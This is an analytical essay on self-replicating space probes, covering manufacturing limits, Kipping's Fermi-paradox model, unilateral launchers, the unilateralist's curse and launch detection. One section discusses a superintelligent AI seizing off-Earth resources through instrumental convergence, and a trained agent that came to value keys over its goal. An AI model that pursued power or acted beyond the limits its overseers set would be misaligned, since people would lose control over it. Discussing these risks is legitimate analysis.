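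Furnaces raise a chicken-and-egg problem, because making their heat-resistant linings requires a furnace. Marinko knows of no study that works out, process by process, how to start this cycle from raw rock, with no atmosphere to vent waste gases into and no water to spare.

NASA's 1980 study of a self-replicating factory assumed 90 to 96 per cent closure, meaning that the factory would make all but 4 to 10 per cent of what it needed and the rest would come from Earth. Marinko replies that the missing few per cent are the hardest items to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. Nearly all electrical insulation is plastic, which comes from oil, and oil exists because living things concentrated carbon over hundreds of millions of years. Glass and ceramics also insulate, but they are brittle, and coating fine wires with them takes different processes. A chip factory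 draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Marinko writes that shrinking all that into a seed of even 100 tons "may be the entire problem".

A finished probe would also have to survive the journey. The longest-running machines in deep space, the Voyager probes, have lasted about 50 years. Engineers have kept them going by using spare systems and switching off instruments. Over tens of thousands of years, radiation would damage crystals, whiskers growing from tin and zinc could short-circuit electronics, and atoms would migrate through solder joints. The equipment meant to repair this damage would age too.

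*Eternity in six hours* discusses ageing very briefly, reasoning that a payload able to stay inert between stars could probably stay inert between galaxies. The journey between galaxies could take up to billions of years, rather than decades or millennia. Time dilation doesn't help enough, since a clock on a probe at 0.99c still runs at a seventh of the normal rate. Cold helps more, because atoms hardly migrate near absolute zero, and some meteorites contain crystals more than four billion years old. But radiation causes damage in the cold too, and a probe's computer, unlike a crystal, has to start up again.

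In *What the Comments Taught Me*, published three days after his first article, Marinko (2026) conceded two points to his readers. He agreed that carbon is plentiful, since organic matter makes up 3 to 5 per cent of carbon-rich meteorites, although a probe would still have to concentrate it. He also accepted that a magnetic field can hold a lump of nickel-iron in place while electric currents melt it, so this job needs no furnace lining. However, the bare metal radiates its heat away, and the coils around it need insulated wire.

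He did not concede the point about metals bound to oxygen. Removing the oxygen takes a hot, corrosive mixture in a container, and even the Swedish method of making iron powder without melting the ore uses long, lined furnaces. Ellery's molten-salt process would also need a vessel, and the small glass reactors he suggests are still only a proposal. One reader from the industry guessed that developing furnace linings for space would take a decade or two, and Marinko called that estimate fair. Neither of them had a solution for chips.

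Another reader proposed a factory ship that would carry a stock of the difficult parts from star to star and build probes that do not copy themselves. Marinko liked the idea but pointed out that the reader had conceded his argument, because the ship could build only as many probes as its stock allowed. That limit would disappoint anyone who hoped to explore the Galaxy with one launch, but a group that wanted to occupy a particular star system might find the number sufficient. If each machine needed ten grams of chips, a ten-tonne stock would be enough for a million machines. So a launch could have large consequences without full closure, at least until the chips wore out.

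The readers' most basic reply was that self-replicating systems already cover the Earth. Marinko answered that life copies itself by tolerating errors and losing most of its offspring, and that it has had billions of years to do so. A probe that worked this way would seed a biosphere, and its makers could not predict what that biosphere would become. This challenges *Eternity in six hours*, which models its 30-gram replicator mainly on an acorn.

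His answer goes too far, though. Oak leaves vary, but an oak's cells build their enzymes to a fixed pattern, atom by atom, more precisely than any machine shop can. The requirement that the probe finish its work within decades is Marinko's own, and if a probe has travelled for a billion years, its launcher can allow another ten thousand for the factory. The acorn is a weak model for other reasons. An oak needs air and rain, and it builds nothing that could launch the next probe.

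### Manufacturing beyond Earth in 2026

Practical work on manufacturing in space remains modest. *From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (2026) reports that several groups have made building elements from simulated lunar soil with heat, microwaves and 3D printers. These elements are useful for landing pads and shielding, but they are much easier to make than bearings or chips. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) finds it credible that, within a few decades, engineers could combine robotic assembly and in-space printing to make a limited range of products. An unattended industrial network would also have to restore its own machines' precision, since worn machines make worse parts.

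The same study shows that output is sensitive to ordinary setbacks. Under its nominal assumptions, a first set of printers makes 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. If the printers run at a fifth of the planned rate, have solar power 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, and produce one faulty part in five, output falls to 2.24 tonnes and each kilogram takes six times as much energy. A self-replicating factory would face such setbacks at every stage, with nobody there to help.

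*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers whether advanced AI might one day run its own industry in space. It predicts that this industry would gradually depend less on Earth. Precision parts and specialised tools would come from Earth at first, and local factories would later take over more of the work.

All this suggests that the first working replicators will weigh tonnes or hundreds of tonnes, but it does not show that a replicator is impossible, and Marinko himself says that physics does not forbid one. The weight matters a great deal for premise 1. A small group could not send a 500-tonne replicator to distant galaxies, but it might be able to send one to nearby stars. With the fusion engine described in the previous section, a 500-tonne replicator would need a launch mass of about 1,640 tonnes to be able to stop from 0.1c. Launching it at 50 per cent efficiency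 would take about two and a half years of the world's present energy supply. A civilisation that used a hundred times as much energy would produce that amount in nine days.

### How rare launches must be

If a single launch can fill a galaxy, and other civilisations arose long before ours, the absence of their probes needs explaining. *Eternity in six hours* extends the puzzle to other galaxies, because probes from millions of them could have reached ours by now. Ellery cites Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 2.5 million galaxies for probes that travel at 0.5c and set out within the last two billion years.

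Kipping turned this into a model with only three parameters. The first is the spawn rate λ, the average number of launches per galaxy per billion years. The second is the speed u at which the probes spread, and the third is the start time t<sub>s</sub>, before which nobody launches. Every launch sends out a sphere of probes that transforms each galaxy it reaches. An earlier launch has reached a given galaxy by today, t<sub>0</sub>, if it happened close enough, within the distance χ that the probes have been able to cover since. Adding up all possible launches gives

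$$X = \lambda\,(t_0 - t_s) + \frac{4\pi}{3}\,n\lambda \int_{t_s}^{t_0} \chi(t')^3\,dt', \qquad f = 1 - e^{-X}$$

Here n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, which Kipping sets at one per 100 cubic megaparsecs. The first term of X counts launches from within the galaxy, and the second counts launches elsewhere whose probes have had time to arrive. The chance that none of these launches has affected a galaxy is e<sup>−X</sup>, so f is the fraction of galaxies that probes have transformed.

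Kipping based one start time on Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five rocky planets, so such planets existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. Adding the 4.5 billion years that Earth took to produce a technological species gives a cautious start time of 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. He also used a start time of 4.5 billion years, which leaves out the wait for planets. He then calculated how common launches must have been for probes to have transformed half the universe by today.

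| Speed of probes | Earliest launch, after the Big Bang | Launches that leave half the universe untouched | The same, per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 galaxies | 1 in 24 quadrillion |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million galaxies | 1 in 100 quadrillion |
| Close to c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion galaxies | 1 in 100 quintillion |

Speed matters so much because the formula cubes χ, which is proportional to u. Probes that travel ten times as fast can therefore fill the same share of the universe with a thousandth as many launches. The change from a mostly empty universe to a full one is also abrupt, because e<sup>−X</sup> falls quickly. If launches were only ten times as common as those in the table, probes would transform 99.9 per cent of all galaxies.

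These results count only launches whose probes never stop spreading, so they leave out a civilisation that explored only its own galaxy. The model also assumes that no probe fails. Kipping deliberately kept it simple so that critics could not dismiss the result by attacking one of many assumptions. In more elaborate models of a single galaxy, settlement spreads unevenly and can leave large empty regions where a young species might see nobody.

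### Why nobody would see fast probes coming

The empty sky is much stronger evidence against slow expansion than fast expansion. If probes left a galaxy 100 million light-years away at 0.1c and transformed everything they passed in ways a telescope could detect, they would take a billion years to get here, and astronomers could watch them approach for 900 million of those years. At 0.99c, the probes would arrive only about a million years after the light from their launch. Searches for waste heat from galaxies full of Dyson swarms have found none, but they would almost certainly have missed an expansion that fast. The main evidence against it is that probes have not transformed the solar system.

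The absence of probes near us is weaker evidence against their existence than it appears. In Kipping's model, observers like us can exist only in regions that probes have not touched. Even if probes had transformed 99.9 per cent of galaxies, all such observers would live in the remaining 0.1 per cent and find no probes at home. Kipping analyses this using two rules for reasoning about one's own existence, which philosophers dispute.

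Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as though chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Finding oneself in an untouched region then says very little about how much of the universe is untouched, because all observers would find the same. The self-indication assumption instead gives more weight to possible universes that contain more observers. If civilisations and launches become more common together, the number of observers is proportional to

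$$\lambda\,e^{-k\lambda}$$

where k collects everything in X that does not depend on λ. When λ is small, few civilisations arise, and when it is large, probes leave them nowhere to arise. The number of observers is greatest at kλ = 1, where probes have transformed 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of all galaxies. On this reasoning, the absence of probes here is quite compatible with a universe in which launches have happened many times.

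Kipping also describes the spawn rate as finely tuned, because humans could not exist if it were higher than about 10<sup>−20</sup> per star per billion years. "Tuned" seems too strong for an upper limit, since any lower rate, including zero, would also allow humans to exist. An event that depends on a long series of unlikely steps could easily be rarer than this limit.

### Rarity, hiding and restraint

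The simplest explanation for the silence is that technological species hardly ever arise. Sandberg says in the University of Oxford's *Silence in the sky* that if humans are the only intelligence, they could decide the fate of the entire universe. In that case, no older civilisation would exist to stop a human launch. Armstrong mentions a bleaker explanation, that civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they spread, which would put humanity at higher risk too.

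Probes might also be here unnoticed. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) argues that the traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from natural processes. An efficient replicator would recycle nearly everything, and he expects its main waste to be clay, which asteroids also contain naturally. He suggests that visitors may have used the Moon as a factory site, where nuclear reactors would have left unusual ratios of isotopes, and that they may have buried something there in exchange for what they took. In 2022, however, he tentatively treated the lack of evidence as a sign that nobody had come. Spacecraft have photographed the Moon at half-metre resolution without finding any artefact, but there has been no comparable survey of the asteroids.

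Kipping's model is based on the assumption that the arrival of probes prevents observers from arising, so hidden probes would fit it poorly. But if probes left living planets alone, humans could exist in a galaxy full of them.

Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, suggests that other civilizations may have launched probes that later died out. He starts from Lotka's law, a pattern first noticed in the number of papers that scientists publish. He proposes that the number of species surviving n serious threats falls roughly as an inverse power of n. If the power is two, ten times as many threats leave a hundredth as many survivors. Peacock thinks probes would face similar odds, but says the idea needs more study. One mathematical weakness is that a population that doubles every generation grows faster than any power law can thin it out. For the probes to die out, losses would have to hit all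 the copies together, as a shared design flaw or an accumulation of copying errors might.

Civilizations might also choose not to launch probes. Several readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), which presents Kipping's results, asked why anyone would bother. One argued that an advanced economy has almost no incentive to send machines on one-way trips, since they would bring no return. That may well be true of most societies, but the argument, like Sagan and Newman's, fails if a single group disagrees.

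How much restraint it would take to explain the empty sky depends on how many civilisations could launch probes. Suppose that one galaxy in a million has ever contained a civilisation able to launch them at close to the speed of light. Half the universe would then stay untouched if only one in a thousand of those civilisations went ahead. If every galaxy had contained one, no more than one in a billion could have done so. Moderate rarity and moderate restraint can therefore explain the empty sky together, although either alone would have to be extreme. Technical difficulty can also contribute.

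The silence is therefore rather weak evidence about whether a human group could build a probe. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that such probes are feasible and, independently, an even chance that civilisations are common enough for feasible probes to have arrived here. Finding no probes rules out the case in which both are true, which lowers the chance that probes are feasible from 50 to 33 per cent. If that person had instead thought it 90 per cent likely that civilisations are too rare, the chance would fall only to 47 per cent. Anyone who accepts the self-sampling argument should lower their estimate even less, because observers would then find themselves in an untouched region whether or not probes are feasible.

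## Who might launch without general consent

Anyone who launches without general consent is likely to be a small part of a civilisation. Near its end, *Eternity in six hours* observes that as a civilisation's total energy supply grows, groups within it that want to settle the universe get closer to being able to start alone. A launch needs the same energy however rich the society is, so its share of the total falls:

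$$s = \frac{E}{P\,T}$$

Here E is the launch energy, P is the civilisation's total power and T is the time the group spends collecting the energy. The 40 antimatter probes for one distant galaxy would take 43 per cent of the world's present energy supply for a year. If the world had a hundred times as much energy, they would take 0.43 per cent, which is what about 35 million people would have if the supply were divided equally among everyone alive today.

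With a complete Dyson swarm, a tiny share of humanity could power a launch. If ten billion people divided the swarm's output equally, each would have more than 600 times the power that the whole world uses now, and one person could collect the energy for a launch to one galaxy in under six hours. A million people could collect enough to reach all 4.13 billion galaxies in about two years and seven months. With heavier replicators of 500 tonnes, the same million could still collect enough to reach one distant galaxy in four days, but would need 44 million years to collect enough to reach every galaxy.

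A group would need more than energy to build a launcher or a replicator, and nobody expects energy to be divided equally. Armstrong and Sandberg suspect that the groups keenest to settle the universe will also be the keenest to take over nearby stars and other energy sources. If so, their share of the energy would be larger than their share of the population.

### Settlers, fugitives and police

Drake warned that a group able to launch probes may not want to. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that everyone would hold back, since evolution would not have produced such uniform motives. They name three kinds of people who already lean toward launching: total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible to exist and so have a reason to fill galaxies with happy lives; space enthusiasts, such as the British Interplanetary Society; and certain religious groups.

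The list shows that the wish is common, but not that many of these people would act on it over everyone else's objections. Most members of the British Interplanetary Society would presumably wait for permission.

Other groups might launch to escape. A persecuted minority or a criminal organisation could aim a few probes at very distant galaxies, fast enough that no pursuer could catch up by the time the authorities worked out the direction. If computers can one day run copies of human brains, the passengers could travel as data, and *Eternity in six hours* estimates that a gram of diamond could store the data for the whole population of Britain. But launching would take a large power supply, which oppressed people seldom control. Escape is more plausible, according to the paper, once a civilisation occupies several star systems, because a dissident group might then have a star of its own.

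To prevent every escape, a dominant group would need to have police probes in most of the places where a fugitive could settle before any fugitive arrived. It could end up taking most of the universe, which it might have no other use for, to stop fugitives who might have taken very little. The same fear could apply to aliens. Two civilisations might each be content to leave the galaxies alone, yet launch because neither trusts the other to do so. Armstrong and Sandberg write that grabbing the universe first always minimises the risk. That is too strong, since police probes can malfunction or fall into the wrong hands, and preparing them might start the race they were supposed to prevent.

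Fear of others may be the most dangerous motive, because it can persuade people who would prefer that nobody launched. A majority could therefore send police probes before humanity had finished deliberating, and it would still be deciding for everyone who disagreed. Such a launch could probably win public support, especially if its backers also cited the paper's remaining motive, which is to protect civilisation from supernovas, gamma-ray bursts and its own wars by spreading out.

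### Olson's cult

In *Capturing the cosmos*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, the physicist Jay Olson expects somebody to launch self-replicating probes late this century. He thinks a small, secretive and dogmatic group is most likely to do it.

Olson begins by asking who would pay. A probe bound for another galaxy would earn nothing for anyone now alive, and no picture from the nearest large galaxy could arrive for at least five million years. People would therefore have to get something in the present for their money, and Olson suggests it would be meaning. The project would offer its members a special place in a story lasting billions of years, and a moral imperative strong enough to justify appropriating galaxies. He considers this a religion under another name, even if it has no god.

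The point about payment is sound for galaxies but much weaker for nearby stars. A probe travelling at 0.1c would reach Alpha Centauri in about 44 years, and its first pictures would reach Earth about four years later, when the younger engineers would still be alive to see them. A project that offers meaning also doesn't have to be a cult. Olson himself describes a new sense of purpose as the real product of the early space programme, which a government ran in public.

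So Olson needs a second step, from religion to cult. He argues that a group that means to use the whole accessible universe must be close to certain of its philosophy before the launch, since nobody can change their mind afterward. He says it will recruit people who are ready to commit fully, and purge those who develop doubts. But people sometimes act irreversibly despite serious doubts, because they think waiting would be worse. A launcher with doubts could also program the probes to accept revised instructions. Purges would also remove people that such a difficult project needs, since those willing to tell a leader that the doctrine is wrong are often the ones who will report a cracked weld.

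Olson argues that launchers would need secrecy because any specific moral programme will have many more opponents than supporters, just as no single religious sect includes a majority of humanity. Opponents could infiltrate or sabotage a large, open organisation, so he expects small groups to do better. He is probably right about detailed programmes, but a government could avoid the problem by choosing a modest one, such as probes that take pictures, make a fixed number of copies and stop.

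Olson imagines a handful of believers forming a "secret network within a few powerful companies", with a charismatic leader, followers in key positions and enough access to develop existing technology a little further for their own purposes. This is the most convincing part of his argument. Such a group could not develop a replicator from nothing, but the scenario requires only that the technology becomes common for other reasons and that some of the people who operate it have plans of their own.

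Olson also sees an incentive to violence. A group whose probes might be overtaken by faster ones launched later would have a reason to prevent all later launches, perhaps by attacking the rest of humanity. He thinks even people who want the universe left alone would need probes to keep others out. He says nobody knows how likely the nightmare version is.

His steps describe one possible launcher well, but they don't show that it is the most likely one. A cult would have the fewest doubts, while governments and companies would have most of the equipment, and it is hard to predict years in advance whether lack of doubt or access to equipment will matter more.

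### An AI acting on its own account

Olson also considers whether a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, might launch probes because extra resources help with almost any sufficiently long-term goal. He doubts this will happen, since it would require humans to put no limits on the AI's behaviour. Confining an AI to a small region of space should be much easier to specify than an instruction such as "make everyone happy". He also thinks that bringing in AI mostly changes the question to why anyone would use an AI to launch probes.

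The opposing view rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including resources and their own survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) names Omohundro and Bostrom as its most prominent advocates. On this view, limiting what an AI cares about does not limit where it acts. An AI that cared only about Earth could still use the matter of other star systems to build defences for Earth, or computers to work out how best to run it. Because probes copy themselves, one successful launch would be enough to do this.

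Olson could answer that the limit should apply to the AI's actions, whatever it cares about. That is a better rule, though it would also have to cover any machines the AI builds and any people it persuades. The larger problem is that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing goals into them, so even an easily stated rule may not become the one the system follows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

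Thorstad nevertheless thinks the case for power-seeking AI is weak. He separates three claims that its defenders tend to treat as one: that power may be useful for many goals, that agents may therefore be likely to pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. The first claim does not establish the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and its answer was no, on moral grounds. This is a weaker argument than the bank example, because an answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how an agent with real power would behave.

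But an uninhabited galaxy, unlike the bank with its depositors, contains no one who could be harmed. Scruples about harming people might stop an AI from seizing control of Earth but not from sending a probe to an empty star system. To hold back from that, the AI would have to care that humanity had not yet decided, which is a less common scruple, even among humans. Thorstad is right that usefulness alone does not show what an agent will do. But an agent has less reason to hold back from launching probes than in the case he discusses, and Olson's confidence that a simple restriction would suffice looks premature.

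### The unilateralist's curse

A bad launch could come from well-meaning people as well as from a cult or rogue AI. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that well-meaning people who judge independently will act too often. In their example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the costs are too high, but one estimates that the benefits are greater and goes ahead, so the most optimistic nation decides for everyone.

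In their model, N agents each estimate the value of an initiative whose true value is V*. Each estimate equals V* plus a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, so F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. If V* is negative, the chance p that one agent wrongly sees a positive value, and the chance P that at least one of them does, are

$$p = 1 - F(-V^*), \qquad P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

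If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent makes the mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes it is about 50 per cent, even though none is biased or selfish.

The same formula works whatever the reason for launching. Suppose that 1,000 groups become able to launch, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of ever doing so. Then

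$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If 1,000 groups each independently have a 0.1 per cent chance of launching, the chance of at least one launch is 63 per cent. To keep the overall chance at 1 per cent, each group's chance would have to be about one in 100,000. The number of groups able to launch also rises as the share of energy needed for a launch falls.

Both inputs are invented, and the formula assumes that the groups decide independently, but human groups read the same books and hear the same arguments. If all 1,000 always decided alike, the chance of a launch would be 0.1 per cent, the same as for a single group. If their decisions were partly linked, the chance would fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no group ever finds a good reason to launch, and a 10 per cent chance that some new argument gives every group a 1 per cent chance of launching.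 Each group's average chance is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one launch drops from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Deterrence changes p. If the threat of punishment cut each group's chance of launching to one in 100,000, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 groups launches would be 1 per cent. But people who mean to leave with their probes have little to fear from punishment at home, and Olson's most extreme believers might not care about it. Suspicion can also raise p. If each group's chance rises to 0.3 per cent because it thinks its rivals are about to launch, the overall chance climbs to 95 per cent. Whether 1,000 armed and watchful groups would be safer than 1,000 indifferent ones therefore depends on whether they fear punishment more than launching second.

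Bostrom and colleagues give a historical case that fits self-replicating probes well. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin had no secret organisation or moral imperative, and he was certain only that rabbits were harmless. His case suggests that probes could be launched by someone who takes the decision much less seriously than Olson's launcher does.

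Careful agents can reduce the curse without talking to one another. Each can reason that its decision to act matters only if everyone else has declined, which is a reason to suspect that its own estimate is too high. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally likely beforehand, four agents do best if each acts only when its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The paper also proposes a broader principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone share information, hold a vote or defer to existing institutions. It acknowledges that such a rule would not clearly have improved history, since mavericks and whistleblowers often turned out to be right. That objection matters less for probes, because a group that wrongly holds back can usually launch later but may be unable to undo a mistaken launch.

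Sharing information would not settle every disagreement over a launch. In the model, an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. With probes, much of the value depends on whose instructions they carry, so two groups could agree on every fact and each still want its own launch and dread the other's. They would need a bargain or a rule that both accept.

Institutions often keep the curse in check. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that a single city could probably afford to start cooling the planet but seems very unlikely to do so against the world's wishes, because countries now settle such matters through long and tedious negotiations. He expects the curse to be strongest for unlikely disasters, under-regulated activities and new technologies, where society has had little chance to learn from its mistakes. A self-replicating probe would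 belong to all three categories.

### Whether somebody wins before anyone launches

All this assumes that many groups will still be able to act when launches become possible, which may be false. Jordan Stone, who works on space governance and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as JordanStone, divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, someone might gain control of Earth, most likely through advanced AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone might gain control of the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. The contest moves to other stars only if that fails too, and Stone thinks this last stage "doesn't matter very much".

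Stone's reasoning depends on the compound growth of solar collectors, which turns a small lead into a large one. If a space industry doubles in size every year, a rival that starts five years late needs 32 times the initial investment to catch up. Stone argues that Earth's entire economy could not compete with a Dyson swarm, and that whoever owned the swarm would control the future. He also thinks that a small group with an early hold on space industry might develop the means to deny others access to space. One commenter, Tom, suspects that growth on Earth alone could give somebody a decisive advantage before anyone industrialises space, and Stone is open to that possibility.

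This is a serious objection to the figure of 63 per cent. If one power already controls the sun's energy, it could be the only group able to launch, and anyone else might need its permission. The fate of the galaxies would then depend on who had won an earlier struggle over AI or asteroid mines. The winner might still be a small group that never asked for everyone else's consent.

Some people who study the problem don't accept Stone's ranking. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and they list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges that would follow. Stone reads them as saying that races to other star systems matter, and acknowledges that his own view may be a minority one.

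The objection also assumes that only the owner of the infrastructure could use it. Companies already launch satellites on rockets that belong to someone else, and a future society might sell solar power and launch time in the same way. A customer would need less than a trillionth of a full swarm's yearly energy output to send 40 lightweight probes to a distant galaxy. Even if the swarm's owner were the most powerful actor in the solar system, it might not notice such a small purchase. If a replicator could weigh 30 grams, a customer could hide it inside an ordinary cargo. Olson's network of insiders would not have to pay for access, because its members would already be running the machines.

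A launcher that accelerates probes to 0.99c would be an enormous, specialised machine, and its operators would have good reason to ask what each renter was sending and where. A group sending a heavy replicator to a nearby star might manage with slower, more ordinary equipment, so it seems the more plausible renter. The power that won Stone's earlier contests could also refuse service to anyone it distrusted. But to use that veto, it would have to inspect the cargo, recognise a replicator, and employ inspectors who didn't share the renter's plans.

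## Detecting a launch and calling it back

Anyone who hopes to stop a launch first has to notice it. They could do so while the launcher builds its equipment, when it fires, or while the probe is in flight or arriving. Noticing the preparations bears on premise 2, that the rest of humanity cannot prevent a launch. Noticing the launch or the probe helps only if premise 3 is false and somebody can still recall or disable a probe that has left.

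In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) finds that when groups from the same species compete for the universe, the one with the most resources wins unless a rival takes it by surprise. A weaker group might therefore do best to launch early and in secret.

### Watching the build-up

Solar collectors turn much of the light they absorb into heat and must radiate it away. According to Ellery, a Dyson swarm would glow in the infrared at 200 to 400 kelvin, most strongly at wavelengths of about 10 to 20 micrometres. Astronomers who saw this glow around another star could mistake it for warm dust. People in the same planetary system could send a spacecraft to check.

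A small project is harder to spot. The collectors for 40 antimatter probes would fit in a square about 50 km on a side, less than a six-thousandth of Mercury's sunlit face. Their heat would not reveal them, because Mercury's dark rock already absorbs about nine-tenths of the sunlight that falls on it. A camera orbiting Mercury would easily show them, but someone would have to keep one there and check the images.

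Even a good picture might not reveal what the collectors were for, because a mining company would also need collectors, furnaces and machinery for throwing material into space. The launcher is a better clue, because a coilgun as long as the distance from Earth to the sun has no obvious commercial use and would be hard to pass off as mining equipment.

*Eternity in six hours* is much more pessimistic about detection, concluding that "discreetly grabbing the cosmos would only be slightly harder than blatantly doing so". The passage is about aliens hiding from astronomers on Earth, who would be unlikely to notice one Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy. Probes that reached the Milky Way could surround a single star with collectors, or put smaller collectors on planets in perhaps a dozen systems, then quietly send slower probes to all the other stars.

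The claim is plausible for observers who are thousands of light-years away and don't know where to look. But a human group preparing its first launch would have neighbours in the same solar system, some of them worried about such a launch. The claim applies better after the launch, because a replicator that had reached an uninhabited system could build anything with nobody nearby to see.

### The shot

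A launcher with 50 per cent efficiency would waste as much energy as it gave the probe. For a 5 kg antimatter probe at 0.99c, that waste would equal about 650 megatons of TNT, or 13 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. A gun as long as the distance from Earth to the sun would take about ten minutes to launch the probe, wasting energy about 250 times as fast as the world now uses it.

A shot could be missed because its waste heat would be spread along such a long gun. Each metre would absorb only 18 megajoules, about as much as burning half a litre of petrol releases. If the gun were made mostly of iron and weighed a tonne per metre, one shot would warm it by about 40°C, and it could then release the heat slowly. Watching for the gun would therefore be much more useful than watching for the shot.

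*Eternity in six hours* lists lasers as an alternative, and these would need no barrel. The light that missed the probe's sail would continue along the probe's course in a narrow beam, and people off to one side would see only the small part that dust scattered towards them. The sail would reflect the rest back towards the laser. Because the sail is moving away, the reflected light's wavelength would be three times the original at 0.5c and 199 times at 0.99c. A detector near the laser could pick up this light, from which people could work out both the probe's speed and its direction. A flat sail would return most of the light to the area around the launcher, so a distant detector would have to rely on light that wrinkles in the sail reflected in other directions.

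A heavy probe going to a nearby star, such as the 1,640-tonne craft described earlier, needs less extreme equipment but more energy. If it used a rocket to accelerate, the exhaust would be bright and the acceleration could last for years, as it does in Freitas's design. Such a launch would be the hardest to conceal and would leave time for a response.

### A mirror in the dark

After the launch, a coasting probe has no exhaust to detect. In *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), who worked at the defence company Raytheon, looked for a signal that any fast craft would give off, whatever its engine. They based their answer on the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, which fills space with about 412 photons per cubic centimetre. A fast craft reflects these photons like a moving mirror.

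The reflection raises the photons' energy. An observer straight ahead of the craft would see radiation that looked as if it came from an object at temperature

$$T_{\text{ahead}} = T\,\frac{1+v}{1-v}$$

where T is 2.73 kelvin, the temperature of the background, and v is the craft's speed as a fraction of c. At 0.99c the result is about 540 kelvin. As the craft went by, the signal would cool quickly while growing brighter, and its source would move against the distant quasars. Yurtsever and Wilkinson know of no natural source that would behave this way between terahertz and infrared frequencies. Their examples show the effect clearly at 0.95c and 0.99c, but it is much weaker at 0.64c.

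They thought that existing technology might be able to detect the signal, but left the detection range for later work. Their formula for the drag on the craft suggests that this range is tiny. A craft with a frontal area of 100 square metres, moving at 0.99c, would feel a force of less than a billionth of a newton and would put about a quarter of a watt into reflected light, which is less than a mobile phone can transmit. For the one-square-centimetre probe in *Eternity in six hours*, the reflected power would be a quarter of a millionth of a watt.

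People at home would also be in the wrong place to see the probe's signature. At 0.99c, the strong signal goes forward, within about eight degrees of the probe's course, so it might help any inhabitants of the target system detect the probe. Anyone watching the probe leave is directly behind it. From there, by the same formula, the reflected radiation would appear to have a temperature of about 0.014 kelvin, far colder than the background.

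Collisions with gas produce more light. *Space races* gives a formula for the heating by interstellar protons, which at 0.99c is about 1.2 megawatts per square metre. A probe with a front of one square centimetre would absorb about 115 watts and glow. Because the probe is moving away, its glow would look redder and dimmer from home, no brighter than a stationary source of three thousandths of a watt. It would be fainter still between galaxies, where the gas is far thinner.

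Braking would release much more energy. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg expect the deceleration to have a characteristic pattern of radiation, but a brief one that an observer would be lucky to catch. A braking rocket also points its exhaust towards the destination and away from home.

If someone on Earth first noticed a replicator by the flash of its braking at Alpha Centauri, the light would have taken 4.4 years to arrive, and an immediate reply would take as long to get back. The replicator would have almost nine years before that reply reached it. The delay would hardly matter with Freitas's slow factory, but if copying were as fast as Ellery assumes, the first copies might already have left.

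### Payloads that nobody approved

People have sent things into space without permission before. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused a licence to Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, for four experimental satellites measuring 10 by 10 by 2.8 cm, and Swarm launched them anyway. According to IEEE Spectrum, the FCC thought they were too small to track reliably and might hit other spacecraft. Swarm had fitted them with GPS units and radar reflectors, but the reflectors worked at a frequency that none of the US military's tracking radars used, as The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018) explains.

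Swarm's satellites went up anyway, on an Indian rocket, on 12 January 2018. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company to launch satellites without authorisation from any government regulator. The firm that arranged the launch appears to have acted in good faith on what Swarm told it, and its president said he had always assumed that people without approval wouldn't launch. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), Swarm admitted what it had done only after the agency found out. It paid a $900,000 penalty. In *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, O'Rielly wrote that the penalty was probably too small to deter anyone, but that the bad publicity might.

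The Swarm case shows that a refusal does not stop a launch if the people who load the rocket never check for it. It is less useful as an example of hiding in space. According to IEEE Spectrum, the tracking company LeoLabs was following the satellites before it knew there was anything special about them, and a later LeoLabs study, which Swarm paid for, found that radar could detect them more than once a day on average.

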